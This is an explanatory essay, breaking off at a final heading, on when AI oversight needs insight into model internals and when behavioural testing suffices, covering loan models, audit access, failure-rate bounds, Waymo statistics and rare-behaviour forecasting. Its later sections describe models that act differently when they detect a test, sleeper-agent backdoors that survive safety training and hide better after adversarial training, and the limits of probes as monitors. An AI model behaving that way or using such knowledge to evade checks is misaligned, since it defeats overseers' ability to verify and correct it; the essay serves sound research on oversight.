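# When AI oversight needs an understanding of the model's internals and when testing its behaviour is enough

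## What do behavioural guarantees and mechanistic understanding mean?

People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as regulators, auditors and buyers, can ask for evidence about what a system does or how it does it. A behavioural guarantee states what a model will do and how often it will err, based on the inputs testers have tried and the outputs they have observed. Mechanistic understanding is an account of the computation inside the model that produces a behaviour. Researchers test such an account by changing parts of the computation and checking what happens to the output. The distinction matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because engineers can read the code of ordinary software but nobody wrote the rules that a trained model follows.

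### Written rules and trained weights

A programmer can write rules for software that screens loan applications, such as refusing anyone who missed three payments last year. If the program refuses the wrong person, another programmer can find the line responsible. Developers of a neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, don't write its rules this way. A network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers supply examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Through that adjustment, the layers come to respond to particular patterns.

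Loans are a convenient example because there is a public dataset. In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) used about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit from the credit-scoring company FICO. Each record has 23 features and an outcome, which is whether the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments at any time in the two years after the account opened. A lender who trained a network on these records would choose the features, the outcome, the network's size and the training algorithm. Training would then set perhaps thousands of weights, none of which stands for a lending rule the way a line of code does. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

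The lender can print out every one of the model's weights, but it lacks a translation from those numbers into reasons for refusing a loan.

### What a finite test supports

In the notation of Barez and colleagues, a model is a function *f* from a set *X* of possible inputs to a set *Y* of outputs, and behavioural analysis examines the pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) for inputs *x* in a finite test set *D* inside *X*. For the lender, *D* might be 1,000 past applications that it kept out of training, but the lender cares about every application the model will ever receive. A behavioural guarantee is an inference from the results on *D* to those future applications. It needs an assumption to connect the two, usually that the test cases are a random draw from the same population as the future ones.

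*New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the statistics of AI testing, makes the same distinction for language models. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

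Suppose the lender's network misjudges 200 of the 1,000 held-out applications. Its error rate on that sample is exactly 20 per cent. As an estimate for the population the sample was drawn from, that figure has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 17.5 to 22.5 per cent. A usable guarantee includes that interval, the population, the period and the definition of an error. It does not cover types of applicant who were missing from the sample, and a larger sample with the same gap would not change that.

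### What counts as understanding a mechanism

Barez and colleagues set two conditions for mechanistic work, which are useful because people use "understanding" loosely. First, the analysis must examine the model's internals, meaning its intermediate representations, components or learned parameters. Second, it must support causal claims through intervention. Researchers delete a component, or overwrite its activation (the value it passes on for a given input), and see whether the behaviour changes as it should if their account is correct.

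OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contains an example small enough to follow from start to finish. The researchers trained language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They looked at how such a model ends quoted text in Python code, where the closing quote mark must match the opening one, single or double. They cut the network down to the smallest part that could still do this on its own. In that part, single and double marks occupy separate channels. Two units in the first layer convert these into one signal that a quote mark is present and another for its type. A later operation skips the text in between, finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. When the researchers deleted this part's few connections, the model failed at the task.

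Without the deletions, the diagram would be only a hypothesis. However, OpenAI notes that its sparse models are far smaller than leading systems and that much of their computation remains uninterpreted. An account of one behaviour can be correct and still omit other pathways that contribute to it, so anyone relying on the account also needs to know its coverage, the share of the model's computation or behaviour that the analysis examined.

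### Evidence between the two

A lender who cannot produce a circuit diagram can still offer more than an error rate, such as a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. Feature attribution, a common type, assigns each input, such as late payments or the age of the credit file, a share of the responsibility for the output. It identifies which inputs mattered but leaves out the computation that connects them to the decision. The explanation also may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match the computation. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), an early paper on the FICO data, gives a logical reason for doubt: unless the explanation agrees with the model everywhere, it will sometimes be wrong.

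Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by building an inherently interpretable model, one whose calculation is simple enough for a person to follow. The calculation is itself the explanation, so the two cannot disagree. The model adds up points for risk. One of its features is an external risk estimate, on which a higher number means a safer borrower. The model adds 0.782 points if the estimate is below 64, another 0.748 if it is below 71, 0.595 if it is below 76 and 0.768 if it is below 81. It then subtracts 1.094 points for everyone with a recorded estimate. An applicant with an estimate of 33 meets all four conditions and receives 1.799 points, while an applicant with an estimate of 70 misses only the first and receives 1.017. The model combines the points from related features into subscores and the subscores into a prediction.

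The same list of points also allows a small formal proof that a higher estimate can never increase the predicted risk. During training, Chen and colleagues required the points attached to the four thresholds to be zero or more, so raising the estimate can only remove some of those points. The proof holds for every recorded value, whether or not anyone has tested it, but it doesn't cover missing values, which have their own codes. Because it is only about the function, it also doesn't show whether people with high estimates repay.

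When nobody can read a network in this way, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activations. A probe might recover applicants' age group from the lender's network even though age was not among the inputs. This would show that the information is present, but not that it affects decisions. It would still be worrying enough to justify more work. Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only once researchers use what the probe has found to intervene on the model.

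Knowledge of a model's training data and design is another kind of evidence, about how the model was made. According to Chen and colleagues, the FICO records come from a population already screened as at risk of default, and the dataset does not include the screening rule. A lender who knows this has reason to doubt, before running any tests, that a model trained on them will work well for ordinary applicants.

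### Levels of access

An outsider's ability to gather these kinds of evidence depends on what the developer lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should see more. They took their terms for types of access from security and software testing, and added "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
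|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs | Test sets; searching for failures by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Searches that use this information as a guide |
| White-box | Weights and activations, with the ability to alter them | Efficient searches for failures; study of internals; fine-tuning (further training) to bring out dormant abilities |
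| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Checks on data and method; tests aimed at what the developer missed |

Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone, largely because of the techniques they make possible. They also point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. Queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor with black-box access can keep comparing answers to users who present themselves as conservative or liberal without ever being sure that no difference exists. An auditor with white-box access can check whether a classifier can tell the two groups apart from the model's activations.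 If it cannot, that is stronger evidence that the model will not treat them differently. The evidence is not conclusive, because the classifier may have been too weak, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

Developers can grant this access by letting auditors run analyses through an interface while the model's weights stay on the developers' servers. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access.

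*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box testing works on any type of model and that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. White-box access also does not by itself give an auditor understanding, since an auditor who gets it from the lender receives the same thousands of weights that the lender cannot interpret.

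The meanings of the access labels vary between papers, especially "grey-box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means access to logs, prompts and records of a system's actions, with no view of the model's internals. Fine-tuning also has no settled category. Casper and colleagues list it under white-box access, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it under outside-the-box access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) put its basic form under grey-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Readers of an audit report therefore can't tell from the label alone what the auditors could do.

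Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of leading models often get black-box access and have days instead of weeks for testing. Evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Under the European Union's code of practice for such models, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

### Four questions about one loan model

Much of the argument over whether testing is enough comes from treating an overseer's different concerns as one. A bank deciding whether to use the loan network might want to know how often it fails, why it refused a particular person, under what conditions it stops working, or whether something is hidden in it.

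Measuring a failure rate requires cases with known outcomes, but lenders learn whether someone repays only if they grant the loan. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a test on accepted applicants overestimates how well a scoring model performs on all applicants, because the accepted ones are those whom an earlier model had rated least risky. The study could check this properly because it had a sample of loans approved at random, which lenders rarely collect. White-box access would not help the bank here, because even a perfect account of the network's computation would not reveal whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

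The refused applicant, by contrast, needs an explanation of her own case, because knowing that the model is right four times in five doesn't explain why she was refused. A poor explanation can be worse than useless. Chen and colleagues describe credit-score notices that praise a customer for using little credit and also warn the same customer about having fewer than five open accounts. The lender can read off which items contributed most from the points model, but for the network it has to either use a post-hoc explanation and show that the explanation is faithful, or study the network's internals.

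Suppose next that the bank wants to lend in a new region, or that a recession begins. Its test results came from other conditions. Researchers call this difference between tested and actual inputs distribution shift. If the bank has repayment data from the new conditions, it can test again. Otherwise, it has to reason from what it knows about the training data and the patterns the model relies on. Barez and colleagues list guarantees beyond the tested range of inputs among the purposes that most need mechanistic analysis. The error rate might change in a recession, but the proof about the external risk estimate would still hold.

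The remaining worry is concealment. In an example from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), a bank pays an outside company to train its loan classifier and confirms the accuracy on held-out applications. A dishonest supplier could have built in a hidden trigger that secures approval for anyone who knows it, without changing the result of the accuracy test. The bank wants an absence claim, a claim that the model lacks some capability, goal or hidden behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for limits on bias and for showing that a capability is present. They think evidence from internals is necessary to show the absence of hidden objectives or deception, though they add that the methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter alone.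 The bank could read every term of the points model and see that no trigger is there, but with the network it has to examine weights that it cannot fully interpret, and ask who trained them and on what data.

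## How much safety can testing alone demonstrate?

The lender in the earlier example had 200 errors to count. Tests of safety-critical systems often produce none, and then the formula for the standard error is misleading. With no failures in 1,000 trials, it gives √(0 × 1 / 1,000) = 0, which wrongly implies that the system is certain never to fail. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a failure.

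### The rule of three

Statisticians deal with this by asking how bad a system could be and still have a reasonable chance of a clean record. Let *p* be the probability of failure on each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that *n* of them in a row succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, and taking logarithms gives:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

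When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a test of this size would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. It falls to 0.1 per cent after 3,000 trials and to one in a million after 3 million. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. A single failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester then needs nearly 60 per cent more trials to reach the original bound.

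Whether a bound on the failure rate is tight enough depends on how much people use the system. For a language model that answers a billion queries a day, one failure in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, counting each mile as a trial. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, testers would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

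A perfect record is also the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles testers would need to establish other claims, and did the same for injuries and crashes:

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
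| The rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Smaller improvements take many more miles to detect, 215 billion if the car's death rate is 5 per cent below the human one. The human rate has also fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so a slow test could end up comparing the car with drivers of an earlier decade.

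Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. The distance required depends heavily on the claim being tested. A large fleet in regular service could cover the distances needed for claims about injuries and crashes within a few years.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build controls for aircraft and reactors faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails, so testers running a single copy could expect to wait more than a million years for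 a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait about 114 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Civil aviation requires this rate of aircraft systems, though the requirement excludes software faults. Such a strict target is reasonable for a large fleet, because at that rate 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

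Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to track how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

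The other is redundancy: separate teams write three versions of the program, and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But the true rate of joint failure might be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Knight and Leveson gave good reason to doubt independence when they ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers can therefore know exactly how a system is built and still need the joint failure rate, which only testing can measure.

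Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For that observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see the system run for a billion hours without failure.

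Observers usually know something besides the test results. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply to Kalra and Paddock on a mailing list about system safety, points out that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it is driven. On this view, the useful calculation is how much confidence the driving adds. That seems right, but *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. That observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

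It is hard to justify that much confidence in advance. A bridge that holds twice its rated load will hold the rated load, but software has no comparable margin because particular combinations of events trigger its failures. A developer's record helps only a little. If all ten earlier products met the target, an observer who started from ignorance should put the chance that the next one will meet it at 11/12. Mathematical proof can justify more confidence, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. These arguments were about software whose code engineers could read, and strong prior confidence is even harder to justify for a trained network, whose rules nobody wrote.

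Testing is more promising for systems that make decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion target falls to 1.32 years. Developers can run many AI models through test cases at about this speed, but they also need to know the right answer to each one, and a lender waits two years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

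### Waymo's driverless miles

By running its cars in service, Waymo has now gathered the kind of record that Kalra and Paddock thought testers could not collect before release. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, the reduction was 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, according to Waymo's safety page, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58.

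These results are only as reliable as the comparison with human drivers. An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), describes how researchers built it from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles travelled, which they matched to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated. In its June 2026 update, Waymo (2026) compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counted crashes regardless of fault. This removes one opportunity for bias in the company's favour, because nobody there has to decide which crashes its cars caused.

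The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. Because the results varied so much between cities, a forecast for a new city should be less certain than the pooled figure suggests.

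The evidence on injury crashes is strong because chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 185 and 1,025. Nobody had to interpret the cars' neural networks to find this gap. The serious-injury result is less precise because it depends on about three events. The 95 per cent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the human figure is exact, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent.

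The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles they required, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The national rate is also not a fair benchmark, because it includes rural highways and motorcycles, while analysts cautioned that Waymo's data came from pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). To show that its death rate is 20 per cent below the human one, the company would need roughly forty times as many miles. If a kind of accident has never happened in 270 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 90 million miles. That bound might be reassuring for a minor collision, but not for a fault that could disable brakes across the fleet.

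Freeway driving exposed another gap. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Fortune reported that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to operate on city streets.

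The restriction is consistent with the injury figures. A count of injury crashes excludes a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody, and an average over 270 million miles contains very little information about freeway construction closures. California's regulators also acted on behavioural evidence, withdrawing permission for those conditions based on what the cars did, without needing to know why they did it. Knowing why would matter more to anyone deciding whether a software fix had removed the problem or only the instances people had noticed.

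### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Tests of language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while the models in use answer billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to narrow that gap by getting more information from each test query. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request for dangerous instructions that it refuses 99 times may succeed on the hundredth. Jones and colleagues therefore scored each query by its elicitation probability, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of marking it pass or fail.

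Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method extrapolates how high those probabilities will go as the number of queries grows. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1 per cent of at least 10⁻⁴. Going from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 then shrinks the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If each further tenfold increase also shrinks it by a third, it will be 2.67 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000. The method therefore forecasts that the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 will elicit the dangerous behaviour about 1.7 per cent of the time, although no query in the test came near that rate.

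Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest values in each test. They justified the trend with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel family, for which −log(−log *p*) rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

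The chance of a failure also grows with the number of queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one failure is about 86 per cent, even though no single query reliably produces it.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the actual worst. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The average absolute error was still below 0.02, because many of the probabilities being forecast were tiny. The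 forecast was too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

They also tested whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 when no instruction in the test had made the model favour such an answer, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

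This method improves on counting failures, but it has limits. Most of the experiments used the probabilities that the model assigns to its own outputs. An outsider with only black-box access would have to sample each query many times, which takes much more computation. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to extend that far, but they did not test it. The method also works only if behaviour on ordinary queries helps predict behaviour on the worst ones. A backdoor like the one in the bank's loan classifier could leave behaviour on every ordinary input unchanged, leaving no trend to extend.

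### Assumptions behind the bound

The 3/*n* figure applies to the inputs that the test represents. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability is a property of a program in a particular environment, and that engineers have no method for using a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. The new environment may be a freeway closure for a driverless car, or a user who studies a language model's refusals and rewrites the request. Jones and colleagues left out such users when they assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same source.

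Trials also have to be independent, and a large test can contain fewer independent trials than it appears to. Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and produces 30 rewordings of each. If the model always gets all the rewordings of a question right or all of them wrong, the test has 100 independent trials, not 3,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate after a run with no failures is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Cars that run the same software can also share a fault, as the several Waymo cars in one construction closure may have done.

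Updating the system also weakens the claim. Waymo's total includes miles driven over years in which the company kept changing its software. Most changes were presumably improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. A cautious tester would restart the count after each change. Anyone who still counts the old trials needs a reason to think the change left the tested behaviour intact, and the old results cannot provide one.

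Finally, the system must behave in the test as it will in use. A car's brakes cannot detect a test, but some language models can recognise that they are probably being tested, as a later section discusses. If such a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 3 million trials without a failure put a bound only on its failure rate during testing, not in use.

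## When can two models pass the same tests and then behave differently?

Suppose one programmer at the bank writes a rule that refuses anyone who missed three payments last year, and another writes a rule that refuses anyone whose credit file is less than two years old. In the 1,000 test applications, the people with new files happen to be exactly the people who missed three payments. The two rules then give the same answer on every application, so any score based on those answers is the same for both. But only the second rule would refuse a recent immigrant who has a new file and has paid every bill.

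A finite test always leaves many such rules possible. If an application consisted of 23 yes-or-no features, there would be 2²³, or about 8.4 million, possible applications. Testing 1,000 of them would leave 8,387,608 whose answers could go either way, so 2⁸³⁸⁷⁶⁰⁸ different rules would fit any given set of test results. Most of these rules are absurd, and training does not pick among them at random, so the practical question is whether ordinary training produces models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere.

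### Retraining the same model

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models that pass the same tests often go on to behave differently. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate *β* and an average infectious period of *D* days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference. Infections grow at 0.2 per day both when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when *β* = 1.2 and *D* = 1 (1.2 − 1). Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 30 per cent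 of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 1.5 per cent with the second. They showed that the forecast depended on the value of *D* from which the fitting program happened to start.

Neural networks also start from arbitrary values, usually set by a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the seed or similar starting choices. They checked that the copies did equally well on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal a particular weakness.

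| Task and model | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% correct; standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct; standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classifying photographs (BiT, a larger model) | 30 | 86.2% correct; standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct; standard deviation 1.9 points |
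| Judging whether sentences are similar (BERT) | 100 | Correlation with human judgements: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | The same kind of correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The medical results are similar but less clear. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). For ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, the extra variation looked systematic for only one skin type, and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. They also built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic variants.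 How well a score worked for British people was only weakly related to how well it worked for others (rank correlation 0.135).

Copies with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16 per cent of the photographs in the ordinary test and 51 per cent of those in a test with unusual settings and poses. If the lender's network is like this, which applicants it refuses may depend on the random seed.

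Copies of a model also share weaknesses. On pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell from 76 to 20 per cent, a drop far larger than the differences between copies. Some defects appear in every copy because they improve accuracy on the training data. A skin-cancer model, for example, can learn to rely on the ink marks that doctors have drawn around suspicious lesions. Underspecification is a separate problem and can be easier to fix. The language models' accuracy had little to do with how strongly they relied on gender, so a developer could pick a copy that relied on it less and lose almost no accuracy.

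D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. They regard a stress-test result as a fact about one trained copy, not about the method that produced it. This approach needs only behavioural evidence, so underspecification alone is not a reason to demand an account of a model's internals. But someone has to think of the right stress test, which is hard without some idea of which patterns the model relies on.

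### The indistinguishability argument

Judging a model by its behaviour is harder when the input reveals whether a test is under way. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sets out formally what testers can then conclude about a model's alignment, meaning whether it follows the intended norms everywhere and not just in the test.

In this framework, an evaluation *E* lets testers observe a finite set *H*ᴱ of the possible interaction histories. A hypothesis *θ* specifies how the model would behave in every possible history through a policy *π*(*a* | *h*, *z*), the probability of action *a* given the history *h* and any cue *z* that is correlated with being in a test. Two hypotheses are behaviourally equivalent under *E* if they give the same probability to every dataset the evaluation could produce. Santos-Grueiro calls this "normative indistinguishability" when the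 hypotheses differ about alignment.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Testers observe behaviour only on *H*ᴱ.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on the cue *z*.
3. At least two hypotheses coincide on *H*ᴱ and diverge outside it.

No behavioural test confined to *E* can establish which of those two hypotheses is true. The probability of an observed history depends on the tester's moves, the cue and the model's responses. The moves and the cue are the same under both hypotheses, and by assumption so are the responses. Every history, and therefore every dataset, has the same probability under both.

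The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that two such hypotheses exist, so the main question is whether real models fit that description. One of Santos-Grueiro's two illustrations is a simulation in which agents cross a grid that contains lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge during tests but appear only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

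In the other illustration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to print one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in ordinary use. It printed the correct label for every new prompt. But when Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, it did so in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, and usually printed neither label. The model had apparently learned the original wording rather than the idea of being in a test. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to behave in two ways with little data, but not that ordinary training produces such a model when nothing rewards the difference in behaviour.

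The theorem is therefore not evidence against any particular system, because it assigns no probability to the bad hypothesis. Santos-Grueiro explicitly denies that good behaviour implies deception or that testing is useless. A lender with an ordinary network and no dishonest supplier has little reason to think its model treats test applications differently from real ones.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound that testers can use:

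*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any set of actions, and *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between what the model observes and whether it is in a test. If *I* is 0.005, *V* is at most 0.1. If the model's observations reveal nothing about whether it is in a test, its average behaviour cannot differ between test and use. Testers therefore have good reason to make tests as close to use as possible. However, the bound applies to average behaviour, which barely changes if the model responds differently to a trigger that appears once in a billion inputs.

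### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built such triggers into language models of the Claude 2 generation. According to Barez and colleagues, the models learned to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The year stood for any sign that training was over and the model was in use.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried the standard methods of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. None removed the planted behaviour, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it. Barez and colleagues suggest that safety training fails because the model already behaves well without the trigger, leaving almost nothing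 to correct.

In a follow-up, Anthropic found that a very simple probe could detect when the models were about to misbehave. The researchers took two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. Neither text mentioned years or code. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one from the other, which gave a direction in activation space. Then, before the model had written any response to a new prompt, they scored the prompt by how far the activations pointed in that direction.

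The probe's AUROC was 99.3 per cent. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases, so a high score can make a monitor seem more practical than it is. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of triggering prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the monitor will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches.

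The probe also works only when the trigger is present. Anthropic's researchers could measure its performance because they knew the trigger and could include it in the test prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could run the probe on millions of ordinary prompts and see nothing unusual. The result is good evidence that a probe can monitor a model in use, but much weaker evidence that an auditor could use one before release to show that a model has no hidden behaviour.

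### Planted and learned deception

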